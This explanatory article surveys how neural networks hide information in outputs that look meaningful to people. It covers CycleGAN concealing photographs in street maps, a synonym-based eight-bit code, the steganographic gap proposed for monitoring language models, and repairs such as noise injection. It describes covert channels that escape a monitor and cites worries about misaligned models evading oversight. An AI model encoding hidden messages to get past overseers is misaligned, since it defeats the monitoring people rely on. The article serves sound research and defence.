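# Neural networks that hide information in outputs that look meaningful to people

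## How a readable output can carry information its reader does not see

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Some networks produce outputs meant for people, such as a street map, a sentence, a score for a named quality or a written explanation. In some systems, a second network then uses that output to rebuild the original input or carry out a task. The second network need not use the output as a person would. It may respond to faint differences in shade or to the choice between two equivalent words, and training may lead the first network to store information in those details. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, reported an image translator that turned aerial photographs into street maps and stored in each map, almost invisibly, the details needed to rebuild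 the photograph.

In these cases, one network, the encoder, produces the output, and another, the decoder, uses it to recover something or to act. The reader is a person, or a program standing in for one, who judges the output by its apparent meaning. A covert channel is any feature of the output that the decoder can use and the reader does not notice or cannot interpret. When networks learn to use such a channel, researchers often call it steganography, an older word for hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.

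### What training rewards

Designers train a network using a loss, a formula that gives each output a number, with lower numbers being better. For an encoder and decoder, the obvious choice is a reconstruction loss. The encoder turns a photograph into something else, the decoder tries to rebuild the photograph from it, and the loss adds up how far the rebuilt pixels are from the original ones. For every weight, gradient descent computes whether the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many examples. This procedure doesn't take into account anything the designers wanted but left out of the formula. If one setting of the weights encodes the photograph in visible shapes and another encodes it equally well in invisible speckle, both have the same loss, and training arrives at whichever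 is easier to reach from the starting weights.

Sometimes designers cannot compute these slopes directly, for instance because the encoder picks whole words and a word is either picked or not. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries outputs, each output gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Training aims to maximize the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. *RL-STPA* (2026), a paper on hazard analysis for systems trained in this way, points out that the reward function implicitly defines all the objectives, including safety. The same applies to readability, so a reward that counts only the decoder's correct guesses gives no weight to whether a person could follow the message.

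If the encoder could pass the original through unchanged, the pair would score perfectly and learn nothing useful. Designers therefore place a bottleneck between the encoder and decoder, a narrow or readable stage through which all the information must pass. In an ordinary autoencoder, which is an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce their own input, the bottleneck is often a short list of numbers that nobody expects to read. When the bottleneck is a map or a paragraph, it must look right and also carry enough information for the decoder. Looking right usually determines only part of the output, because many slightly different grids of pixels look like the same street map and many sentences have the same meaning. The choice among these versions can carry information that a reader does not see.

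A channel also needs a decoder that responds to it, and joint training, in which encoder and decoder learn together, can create one from scratch. Suppose an encoder describes photographs in words and, by an accident of its starting weights, writes "sofa" instead of "couch" a little more often when the photograph shows water. The decoder's loss falls slightly if it predicts water whenever "sofa" appears. Once it does, the encoder's loss falls too if it writes "sofa" for water more consistently, which makes the decoder's prediction more reliable. After enough rounds, the two networks use "sofa" to signal water, though nobody designed this convention. Freezing the decoder breaks this loop, although an encoder can still exploit any odd sensitivities the frozen decoder already has.

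### Information for whom

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so picking out one of 256 equally likely possibilities takes eight bits. In the standard theory, which Claude Shannon founded, the amount of information in a message does not depend on who is looking at it. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the plain one because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though the person holding it may be unable to read it.

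Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that does depend on the observer. They describe an observer by a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods, the ones within its skill and computing power, and ask how well the best method in the family can guess an unknown $Y$ after seeing $X$. The remaining uncertainty is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

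where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that method $f$ assigns to the true answer $y$ once it has seen $x$. A confident right guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The information that this observer can use is the drop in uncertainty that $X$ brings, compared with guessing blind:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

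If the family contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's quantity. For a more limited observer it can be far smaller, and computation can create usable information, which Shannon's theory rules out. Decrypting a letter, for example, adds nothing in Shannon's sense but takes a human reader from about zero usable bits to many. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the measure as "observer-relative" and cites as an advantage that it puts very different comparisons on one scale.

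With this in hand the word "hidden" gets a definition. An output hides information when the decoder recovers more from it than a reader who goes by its meaning. If $Z$ is the output and $Y$ is what the decoder has to recover, the amount hidden is

$$I_{\text{decoder}}(Z \to Y) - I_{\text{reader}}(Z \to Y)$$

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) give a more general version, the steganographic gap, in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They compare a receiver, who knows the code, with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability who does not. Each party's gain is how much the message improves its performance on some task, and the gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's. If the task is scored by accuracy, the gap is in percentage points. With a logarithmic score, the gains reduce to the usable information of Xu and colleagues,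 and the gap is in bits.

Older definitions of steganography are based on whether a message can be statistically distinguished from innocent messages. Applying them requires a set of messages known to be innocent. Anwar and colleagues object that nobody has such a set for a language model's reasoning text, since collecting it would mean already knowing which texts contain a code. Their definition doesn't need one because it is based on what the message enables each party to do.

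The gap between what the decoder and the sentinel get from a message depends on the choice of sentinel. A more capable sentinel may crack the code, which closes the gap even though the message is unchanged. A badly chosen one can produce a gap where there is no code, as when a page of French is given to someone who reads only English. Anwar and colleagues therefore ask that the decoder and sentinel have comparable abilities. This is hard to achieve when the decoder is a network trained on a huge number of outputs and the sentinel is a person who sees only a few. A positive gap can mean that the output contains a private code, or that the decoder is better at drawing conclusions from the plain meaning. Telling these apart takes an experiment on the output itself.

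### Eight synonyms, eight bits

Eight words in the sentence "The doctor almost bought a large sofa at the shop across the street last autumn" have a ready substitute. With all eight swapped, it becomes "The physician nearly purchased a big couch at the store across the road last fall." Each word can be swapped independently, so there are 2⁸ = 256 versions of the sentence, all with the same meaning.

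An encoder sees one of 256 equally likely photographs, none of which has anything to do with doctors or sofas, and chooses a version of the sentence. It writes the photograph's number as eight binary digits, then uses the original word for each 0 and the substitute for each 1. Photograph 178 is 10110010, which gives "The physician almost purchased a big sofa at the shop across the road last autumn." A decoder with the same table reads off the eight digits and identifies the photograph every time, so its uncertainty falls from eight bits to zero. A reader who goes by meaning learns about a doctor and a sofa but still has a one in 256 chance of naming the photograph. The sentence therefore hides eight bits, which is the difference between what the decoder and the reader learn about the photograph.

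The same sentence hides nothing from a reader who only wants to know what the doctor nearly bought, or from one who has the table.

Someone can test where the information sits by intercepting the sentence and tossing a coin for each of the eight words, keeping the word on heads and swapping it on tails. The decoder then receives a random one of the 256 versions, unrelated to the photograph, and is back to one chance in 256 of being right. The sentence's meaning to the reader does not change. If each word instead has only a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, all eight digits get through in 43 percent of cases (0.9⁸), and the sentence still carries about 4.2 bits. Neither experiment would have affected a decoder that worked from the plain meaning.

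The experiment can miss some codes, because an encoder could also hide information in the order of the clauses or the choice of facts to mention, and swapping synonyms changes neither. An unchanged score therefore rules out only a code that depends on the replaced words, though a drop to chance is good evidence of a code in the wording.

Programmers built such schemes by hand long before anyone observed networks learning them. Topkara, Taskiran and Delp (2005), in *Natural Language Watermarking*, repeat an example in which "Midshire is a ... little ..." takes one of five adjectives and either "city" or "town". The sentence therefore has ten versions and can carry a little over three bits. The five adjectives include "wonderful" and "decent", which differ in meaning. True synonyms are scarce, and a program must also work out the intended sense of a word, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank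 or a lender, before replacing it. Topkara and colleagues judge synonym methods unsuitable for watermarking because a watermark has to last, and one made with synonyms does not survive attacks.

In practice, text carries correspondingly little hidden information. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019) cites about two bits per tweet for a system that edits existing text, so eight bits in one short sentence is a high estimate. A trained encoder generates its own text, and according to the same paper, systems that do this can carry roughly ten times as much as those that edit.

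An attentive reader might notice something odd without being able to read the message. The 256 versions mix British and American usage, and it is a little unusual for one person to write both "shop" and "fall". *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) lists some hand-built methods that choose between British and American variants, and others that preserve normal word frequencies to defeat statistical detection. A learned code has no such precaution unless something in the training encourages it.

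### What "hide" claims

In ordinary speech, hiding requires someone who wants to keep a secret. In the standard story from the steganography literature, which Anwar and colleagues retell, two prisoners plan an escape through letters. They know a warden reads the letters, so they disguise the plan.

Unlike the prisoners, a network trained with a reconstruction loss can hide information without representing a reader or wanting to deceive one. Chu and colleagues put both "hide" and "cheat" in quotation marks when they describe their image translator. By their account, the loss was intended to make the network express the photograph's content in meaningful elements of the map. But the loss measured only whether the photograph could be recovered, not how the map carried the information, and training produced a method that the designers had not thought to exclude. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes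 the general point about reinforcement learning, where a learner maximizes its score "without awareness of unspecified boundaries".

Training can nevertheless favour concealment. Designers often add a second penalty for outputs that look wrong, such as maps that don't look like maps or sentences that don't sound like English. This penalises visible marks but not faint ones, so gradient descent moves information into marks too faint for the penalty to register. "Hide" fairly describes the effect on the reader, but claiming that the network has a motive to hide information would require separate evidence, for example that the encoder behaves differently when its input indicates that someone will examine the output.

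Anwar and colleagues consider a model's motive when they explain why the subject matters, since they worry about misaligned models evading oversight. However, their gap compares only what two parties can do with a message, so an accidental code and a deliberate one of equal strength would give the same number.

### Extra information, changed meanings and useful falsehoods

The hidden message in the doctor sentence is separate from its apparent meaning. The sentence can be true, and a reader can believe it without harm, while its wording also encodes the photograph's number. Replacing words with random synonyms removes the number without making the sentence false.

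An encoder and decoder can also give words new meanings. Suppose the two are trained together on photographs and come to use "dog" for any picture that contains water. The code then replaces the word's ordinary meaning instead of accompanying it, and a reader who takes the message as English will wrongly expect a picture of a dog. The synonym test is a weak guide here, because whether replacing "dog" with "hound" breaks the code depends on whether the decoder responds to the exact word or treats similar words alike. A better check is to give the messages to people who know only ordinary English and see whether they can do the decoder's task.

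A false statement can help the decoder even when every word in it keeps its usual meaning. If a photograph shows the harbour at Lisbon and the encoder writes "the harbour at Porto", a decoder that has learned roughly what Portuguese harbours look like will rebuild the picture better than it would from "a harbour", and the loss will fall. The statement contains no private code. A reader with the same general knowledge could sketch the same picture from it, so the gap in bits may be zero, and changing "harbour" to "port" makes no difference. But the reader will still believe the picture shows the wrong city, and only comparing the statement with the photograph would reveal the error.

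## Aerial photographs hidden in street maps

Chu and colleagues studied CycleGAN, an image translator that Zhu, Park and colleagues had introduced earlier that year in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017). It turns pictures of one kind into pictures of another, such as horses into zebras, summer landscapes into winter ones, or aerial photographs into street maps. Many earlier translators learned from matched pairs, such as a photograph and a map of the same block. Matched pairs are often hard to collect, and they do not exist for horses and zebras, because nobody can photograph the same animal as both. CycleGAN needs only a collection of each kind of picture, with no record of which pictures correspond.

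### Learning to translate without matched pairs

CycleGAN consists of four networks that train together. Two are generators. $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map $Fx$, and $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph $Gy$. (This notation follows Chu and colleagues; the original CycleGAN paper swaps the letters.) The other two are discriminators, which learn to tell real images from generated ones. One discriminator receives real maps and maps made by $F$, and training pushes its score towards 1 for real maps and towards 0 for generated ones. $F$ has a lower loss when its map scores closer to 1. The map discriminator therefore stands in for a reader who checks only whether an image looks like a map. The second discriminator does the same job for photographs and $G$.

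A map can look right and still show the wrong place. $F$ could satisfy its discriminator by answering every photograph of Brooklyn with a convincing map of some part of Queens. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many translations produce the same overall collection of maps, and that training on appearance alone often collapses, with every input giving the same output. To tie each map to its own photograph they added cycle consistency, the requirement that translating an item into the other domain and back returns the original, as a sentence put into French and back into English should come out unchanged. The penalty for failing is

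$$\|GFx - x\| + \|FGy - y\|$$

The first term measures the distance between a photograph and the version recovered after converting it to a map and back. The second does the same for a map converted to a photograph and back. Zhu and colleagues calculated the distance from absolute differences between pixel values, and gave this penalty ten times the weight of the loss from the discriminators.

In each training step, $F$ turns a photograph into a map, the discriminator scores the map, and $G$ rebuilds the photograph from it. The program compares the rebuilt photograph with the original and passes the error backwards through $G$ to calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each colour value in the map would make the rebuilt photograph more accurate. It then adjusts $F$'s weights to produce those changes and $G$'s weights to make better use of the map. A parallel calculation starts from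 a real map.

Zhu and colleagues describe the system as two autoencoders, each of which translates an image into the other domain and back. In the one that starts with a photograph, $F$ is the encoder, $G$ is the decoder and the map is the bottleneck.

They also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. In this test, the network had to convert photographs of street scenes into label maps, which use one colour for each type of object. The full method coloured 58 per cent of pixels correctly. Without the discriminators, accuracy fell to 10 per cent and the outputs no longer resembled label maps. Without the cycle penalty, accuracy was 53 per cent, but the network produced the same label map for every photograph.

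For street maps, Zhu and colleagues used 1,096 training images from in and around New York City, each 256 pixels square. When people were shown a real map and a generated one, they picked the generated map as the real one in 23 per cent of trials, where 50 per cent would mean they could not tell the two apart. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that photographs reconstructed from the generated maps were close to the originals, even though aerial photographs are much more varied than maps. They recorded this as a finding about reconstruction quality and did not ask how a sparse map could contain enough information to rebuild a photograph.

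### Dots on a white roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs (passes through the data). They then gave it a photograph that was not in the training data, which included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. $F$ produced a map that showed the roof as a flat grey area, but the dots reappeared in their original places in the photograph that $G$ rebuilt from that map.

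$G$ could not have memorised this roof, because the photograph was new. If it had only learned that white roofs often have dots, it could have added plausible ones but would not have reproduced the actual pattern. $G$ receives only the map, so the map had to contain the dots in some form. Chu and colleagues saw the same effect with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and also when they trained CycleGAN on other kinds of images.

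They next looked for the missing detail directly, using adaptive histogram equalization, which stretches the contrast around each pixel to make faint differences visible. This revealed a fine texture in areas of a generated map that had looked empty. A real map from the training set, processed the same way, lacked this texture. Engineers call such a texture high-frequency because its values change from one pixel to the next, whereas a road or a park is low-frequency and changes over many pixels.

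The visible texture could be a harmless by-product of how $F$ generates images, so Chu and colleagues had to disturb it to test whether $G$ depended on it.

### Noise, compression and two pasted trees

Their main test added random noise $z$ to a generated map and measured how far the rebuilt photograph moved:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\big\|G(Fx + z) - GFx\big\|_1$$

Here $G(Fx + z)$ is the photograph that $G$ rebuilds from the noisy map, $GFx$ is the one it rebuilds from the clean map, and $V$ is the average difference between the two, which Chu and colleagues estimated over 50 aerial photographs. They varied the noise's amplitude $\epsilon$, which sets how much it changes each value, and its spatial correlation $\sigma$, which sets how smooth it is. At low $\sigma$ each pixel changes independently of its neighbours, and at higher $\sigma$ neighbouring pixels brighten or darken together.

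$V$ came close to its maximum once the amplitude reached 3/256, about 0.01 on a scale from black to white. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this is a change of three levels, which nobody looking at the map would notice. Smooth noise did little harm, and $V$ had dropped to about its minimum once the correlation reached 2. Saving the map as a JPEG, which shrinks the file by discarding some of the image's detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

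These results indicate that most of the information about the photograph is in a faint, high-frequency signal. The test is the image counterpart of randomly swapping synonyms in the doctor sentence. It is limited because $V$ compares the noisy reconstruction with the clean one, rather than with the original photograph, so it measures how much the output changes, not how much information survives. A generator that only amplified noise would also have a high $V$. But the roof dots had already shown that the map contained detail nobody could see, and faint noise would obscure a faint signal.

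CycleGAN's loss contains no term for secrecy, but it learned to hide information in frequencies similar to those used by networks trained to hide images on purpose. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) examines 11 of these networks by subtracting each original picture from the version with a hidden image inside it. Across 83,050 pictures, most of the networks hid the content mainly in middle and high frequencies.

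Chu and colleagues then asked how the code is organised. They took a photograph $x$ with a grass field and edited a tree onto the field, which gave a second photograph $x'$. In another copy, $x''$, they put the tree somewhere else. $F$ turned all three into maps, and subtraction showed what each tree had added:

$$\Delta' = Fx' - Fx \qquad\qquad \Delta'' = Fx'' - Fx$$

When they added both differences to the original map and passed the sum to $G$, the rebuilt photograph had both trees and no unexpected flaws, though $F$ had never produced a map for a field with two trees. Scaling a difference up or down also changed the output roughly in proportion. For small changes of this sort, then, $G$ is approximately linear: the effects of two changes add, and half the change has half the effect. In symbols,

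$$G(Fx + \Delta' + \Delta'') \approx GFx + dG\,\Delta' + dG\,\Delta''$$

where $dG$ is the slope of $G$ at the original map.

The signal for a tree depends on the picture around it, so the code is still far from having one reusable pattern for each object. When Chu and colleagues added the tree difference to an entirely different map, a tree did not always appear, and the output sometimes had odd artefacts. The difference $\Delta'$ also extended far beyond the tree. $G$ still rebuilt the tree after they masked out the distant pixels, and they do not say what those pixels contributed.

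### Any photograph from almost any map

In their last experiment, Chu and colleagues worked backwards. They chose a target photograph $x^*$ and searched for a map that would make $G$ produce it:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|Gy - x^*\|$$

They kept $G$ fixed, started from an existing map $y_0$ and used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels. Almost any starting map would work. They illustrated this with two arbitrary maps, both adjusted to produce the same target photograph, and each looked identical to its starting map. The formula has no term for staying close to the starting map, but the search found a solution nearby.

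The starting map need not resemble the target at all, so its streets and parks barely constrained the photograph that $G$ produced. This is hard to see in $F$'s own maps, because their visible content and hidden signal come from the same photograph. When the search separates the two, $G$'s output matches the hidden signal.

Inputs like $y^*$ are called adversarial examples. Someone has altered them slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives an output it should not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly and a near-identical copy that it labels as something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make an image classifier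 give a chosen wrong answer, and made one well-known classifier label various ordinary pictures as ostriches.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. Suppose one part of a network multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight of average size $m$ and adds up the results. Shifting every input value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image 256 pixels square has 196,608 values. With shifts of 3/256 and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum rises by about 23, though no single change is visible. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect a sort of "accidental steganography", three years before anyone reported it in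 CycleGAN.

Random noise of three levels drastically changes $G$'s output. By contrast, one of Szegedy and colleagues' ordinary digit classifiers still gave 51 per cent correct answers under random noise that left the digits hard to read, although tailored changes many times weaker reduced its accuracy to zero. The measures aren't the same, but the contrast makes sense if $G$ relies on a signal about as faint as the noise and the classifier does not.

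Chu and colleagues use the search for $y^*$ to explain how the hidden signal arises. The search adjusts the pixels of one map so that $G$ will produce $x^*$ from it. Training with the cycle penalty has the same goal for every photograph $x$, but it adjusts the weights of $F$, which makes the maps. They therefore describe CycleGAN training as a continual adversarial attack on $G$, with $F$ as the generator of adversarial maps. Since plain gradient descent finds such maps easily, they consider it "nearly certain" that training leads $F$ to make them too. This doesn't strictly follow, because the search can tailor a map to one photograph, while $F$ must use the same weights for all of them. However, the roof dots and the noise test show the signal in maps that $F$ made itself.

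In an ordinary attack the target network stays fixed, but here $G$ is also being trained, and its loss also falls when the attack succeeds. Chu and colleagues therefore describe $G$ as cooperating by becoming increasingly susceptible. They repeated the search at different stages of training and found that the necessary change, the distance from $y_0$ to $y^*$, shrank as training went on. This is consistent with the loop of joint training, since a more sensitive $G$ can work from a fainter pattern. But they give no figures for the decline and did not train a comparison $G$ without the cycle penalty, so the result can't show whether $G$ was cooperating or simply becoming more sensitive in general. For contrast, they cite earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, another kind of encoder and decoder, in which an attacker had to change the input noticeably to get the desired output.

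Because of this sensitivity, anyone who can alter a map slightly can choose the photograph that the network produces from it. Chu and colleagues also warn about any loss that passes one network's output through another, because the first network may exploit the second's susceptibility to adversarial examples.

The map discriminator might have prevented this, since it trains on $F$'s maps and could in principle learn that they contain a texture real maps lack. The signal was still there after 500 epochs, so the discriminator evidently did not suppress it. Chu and colleagues did not investigate why.

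### Many photographs, one map

Chu and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between the two domains. One map fits a vast number of photographs, which differ in roof colour or tree position. Two photographs might be identical except for one roof, with a brightness of 40 in the first and 200 in the second. A normal street map shows both roofs as the same grey. If $F$ produces exactly the same map for both photographs, $G$ must output the same brightness for both roofs, and its two errors add up to at least 160. If $F$ instead makes the grey one level lighter for the second roof, a change too small to see, $G$ can reproduce both roofs exactly and the penalty falls to zero.

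Aerial photographs have higher entropy than maps, meaning that it takes more bits on average to specify one. The cycle penalty requires perfect recovery of the photograph, which is therefore impossible from the map's visible content alone. Chu and colleagues expect networks to hide information wherever two domains have no natural one-to-one match, so they suggest giving the map an extra channel for the surplus detail. *StegoGAN* (2024), which introduces another image translator, describes the hiding of mismatched information as a known property of CycleGAN-based methods.

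The explanation fits the observations, but Chu and colleagues did not test it by varying the mismatch and measuring how the signal changed. A mismatch makes some hidden channel necessary for perfect recovery, but a network could still hide information when the two domains are equally rich, because the cycle penalty does not depend on where the information is stored.

How much could a map hold? Chu and colleagues did not measure it, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. A colour image 256 pixels square has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Suppose that $F$ can leave each value alone, raise it by one level or lower it by one level, and that $G$ can always tell which. Three equally likely options carry $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, so the total is

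$$256 \times 256 \times 3 \times \log_2 3 \approx 312{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

This is about 39 kilobytes, nearly 39,000 times the eight bits in the doctor sentence. The uncompressed photograph takes up 197 kilobytes, so it would not fit, though a compressed version might.

The figure is an illustration, and an upper limit under those assumptions. *Hiding data inside images using orthogonal moments* (2019) distinguishes embedding capacity, the most that an image can hold, from steganographic capacity, the smaller amount that it can hold with a negligible chance of detection. The 39 kilobytes are an embedding capacity. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of deliberate marking methods, adding more bits may also make the picture look worse or the message easier to damage. One assumption instead makes the figure too low, because networks usually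 pass images to each other as unrounded numbers, with finer gradations than the 256 levels of an image file.

### The "cheating AI"

Chu and colleagues presented the work at a 2017 conference workshop called "Machine Deception". The first reaction was calm. Clark (2017) summarised the findings accurately under the heading "Accidental steganography" in *Generative steganography, automated data fuzzing with imgaug*, an issue of his AI research newsletter. About a year later, the general and technology press presented the story differently. Hackaday's *Cheating AI Caught Hiding Data Using Steganography* (2019) described a Google experiment that "went wrong". Techzine's *Smart AI hid makers’ data to cheat on its tasks* reported that the system had withheld information from its creators, who had been trying to speed up map-making. Gadgets 360's *Clever Artificial Intelligence Hides Information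 to Cheat Later at Given Task* described AI as so intelligent that it was learning when to hide things.

Little of this is in the paper. Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about a thousand images of each kind to study how it behaves, and they don't mention a project to make maps faster. They also found no sign that the network decides when to hide something, since the effect appeared with nearly every photograph. The paper does use the word "cheat", but in quotation marks.

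UnHerd (2019) objected to the headlines and concluded that there was "no conscious calculation of any kind", but its own account of the mechanism is also inaccurate. It says the researchers ran the translation in reverse as a later step, when both directions were part of training from the start. It also describes a blind search that generates a vast number of solutions and discards the failures. CycleGAN trains by gradient descent, which is how it can find a code spread thinly over thousands of pixels that trial and error would be unlikely to find.

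The August 2026 retelling in *AI Finds A Way* is closer to the source, and it presents the case as collusion between two networks that share a goal, which matches the argument about $G$'s cooperation. In places it claims more than Chu and colleagues measured. It says the generator hid a "full-resolution blueprint" of the photograph in the map. The rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals, but nobody determined how much detail the signal held, and $G$ may well have filled in some of it from what it had learned about aerial photographs in general. The retelling also places the roof dots in the pixel noise of the grey patch. That is plausible, because the nearby pixels were enough to restore the pasted tree, but Chu and colleagues did not run the masking test on the roof, and the tree's signal spread well beyond the tree.

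*AI Finds A Way* also claims that the generator hid the photograph instead of learning the intended translation, in which a certain cluster of pixels means a building. Chu and colleagues more cautiously suggest that preventing the hiding might force the network to learn more meaningful correspondences. Their maps looked realistic, but they did not measure whether the streets and buildings were in the right places.

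## Attempts to remove the hidden signal from translated images

Chu and colleagues attributed the hidden signal to the fact that a photograph contains more information than a map. Later fixes to CycleGAN tested that explanation, although most of their designers only wanted better images. If the extra information is the only cause, the signal should disappear when the network can pass that information through another channel, and it should never appear when the output can visibly show everything in the input.

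### Noise between the two translations

The cheapest repair damages the map before the second generator receives it. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, changed the cycle penalty for photographs to

$$\|G(Fx + z) - x\|$$

where $z$ is fresh random noise in every training step. The noise scrambles any faint code that $F$ writes, so the rebuilt photograph stays wrong and gradient descent gains nothing from the code. For street maps they used noise of about eight levels out of 256. This was the smallest amount that kept details such as road texture, which a map should not contain, out of the rebuilt photographs.

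They also tried a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and must pick out the fake. The ordinary discriminator never receives a real and a generated picture of the same place, and they suggest this is why it misses the signal. But it isn't obvious why the guess discriminator should discourage hiding, since it never receives the map and couldn't tell a perfect reconstruction from the photograph.

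To measure how much information the network hid, researchers replaced every pixel of a generated map with the nearest colour from the palette of real maps. This removes faint variations but keeps the roads and parks. They then recorded how much worse the photograph rebuilt from the map became. They ran the test on aerial photographs and on frames from a driving game, which the network turned into label maps.

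| Training method | Extra error after rounding, game | Label accuracy, game | Extra error after rounding, maps | Label accuracy, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 0.226 | 21.8 | 0.233 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 9.2 | 0.240 | 12.3 | 0.242 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 0.237 | 7.5 | 0.241 |
| Network trained on matched pairs | – | 0.404 | – | 0.301 |

Chu and colleagues had suggested that a network unable to hide information might learn more meaningful correspondences. The repaired networks relied much less on faint detail, but their translations were only about one percentage point more accurate, which left most of the accuracy gap between them and a network trained on matched pairs.

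Some of the comparisons also changed the weights on the cycle penalty along with the method being tested. On the game frames, Bashkirova and colleagues used weights of 10 and 10 for the ordinary network but 5 and 3 for the one with noise. They used lower weights with the guess discriminator on both datasets. A weaker cycle penalty puts less pressure on the network to hide information, so it may account for part of the improvement. On street maps, the networks with and without noise had the same weights, so the drop in extra error from 21.8 to 12.3 is better evidence that noise helps.

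Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, found a larger benefit on photographs of city streets. Adding noise raised the overlap between predicted and correct labels to 5.7 percentage points above the same CycleGAN without noise, and 4.9 points above a labelling network with no cycle. Without noise, the CycleGAN scored 0.8 points below the network with no cycle. They attribute this to the hidden signal, which they say made reconstruction too easy for the network to learn much from it.

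### Hiding with no surplus to hide

Bashkirova and colleagues also tested computer-generated scenes. The task was to replace one actor with another while keeping the actions, background and lighting the same. Each picture has one correct counterpart, so there is no extra information to hide. The ordinary CycleGAN was still sensitive to faint noise in its translations, scoring 6.5 on the researchers' measure of sensitivity, compared with 1.1 after training with noise. Translation error also fell, from 32.5 to 22.2. They conclude that hiding occurs even in one-to-one tasks. The evidence is indirect, because a network can be sensitive to noise without decoding a hidden signal, and training with noise would make almost any network less sensitive.

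Cell images provide a clearer case. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn masks, plain shapes marking the positions of cell nuclei, into realistic microscope images. They wanted labelled images for training other networks without paying experts to label real ones. A microscope image can show a nucleus wherever the mask has a shape, so nothing in the mask needs to be hidden. Yet in one example, the generated image contained only one visible nucleus, and the second generator, which turns images back into masks, recovered the full mask almost perfectly. Stretching the image's contrast revealed a pattern in the apparently empty background.

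In this task, the extra detail is in the microscope image, which has textures that the mask lacks, so Chu and colleagues' explanation can't account for hidden masks. Utz and colleagues attribute them to the discriminator instead. An image with several nuclei missing looks as real as a complete one, so the first generator is barely penalized for leaving them out, and a faint copy of the mask satisfies the cycle penalty.

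Utz and colleagues compared three fixes, each applied only when computing the cycle penalty. Their own fix was a filter that deletes the highest half of the image's frequencies. The other two were adding noise and using a denoiser, a network already trained to clean up noisy pictures. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, had placed such a denoiser between the two generators when translating daytime scenes into night-time ones. For each version, Utz and colleagues trained a nucleus-finding network on generated images, with the recovered masks as labels, and tested it on real images. A hidden mask spoils this training because the labels then include nuclei that the image does not show.

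Without repair, 74 per cent of the nuclei the network detected were real. The figure was 94 per cent with the filter, 92 per cent with the denoiser and 87 per cent with noise, but noise made training unstable and some runs produced poor data. A combined score for false and missed nuclei rose from 69 to 74 with the filter and 75 with the denoiser. With noise, it averaged only 50 and varied enormously over three runs. Under a stricter matching rule, the filter scored highest, at 67, compared with 43 without repair. On a more uniform set of cells, where Utz and colleagues think less information was hidden, the filter improved the score under the stricter rule by 8 points instead of 24.

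With the hidden signal filtered out, the mask recovered from each generated image now agreed with that image, so the pair made good training data. However, the generated images still did not match the masks that the network started from, and they could leave out nuclei.

### A separate route for the surplus

Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth image channel beside red, green and blue. Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues built something similar in *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) and tested it by translating between photographs of shoes and outline drawings, which do not show colour. An extra network compares each photograph with the drawing made from it and produces a code, a list of numbers describing what the drawing leaves out. The second generator rebuilds the photograph from the drawing and the code. Another discriminator pushes the codes to resemble random numbers from a bell curve,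 so that a user can later combine a real drawing with such numbers and get a plausible shoe.

For comparison, Almahairi and colleagues trained a version whose generators received random numbers but had no network to compute a code. Given a real drawing and five sets of random numbers, this version produced five differently coloured shoes. Given a drawing it had made itself, it produced the same shoe five times, because the colour was already hidden in the drawing and the random numbers made no difference. Augmented CycleGAN produced varied shoes from both kinds of drawing, and adding noise to the drawings degraded its reconstructions less.

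The extra route also improved the results. A search for the random numbers that best reproduced each of 200 test shoes gave an average pixel error of 0.070, compared with 0.079 for the version without a computed code. On a task that turned male faces into female ones, a score for variety among the outputs was 0.108, compared with 0.008.

This supports Chu and colleagues' account for tasks where one kind of image contains more information than the other. When the network was given a separate code in which to store the colour, it used it. The network could still hide a faint signal in the drawings without being penalised by the loss, and Almahairi and colleagues claim only that the information is no longer "completely hidden" there. The code is no easier for a person to read than the old signal was, but its location is known.

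### A face editor that ignores the request
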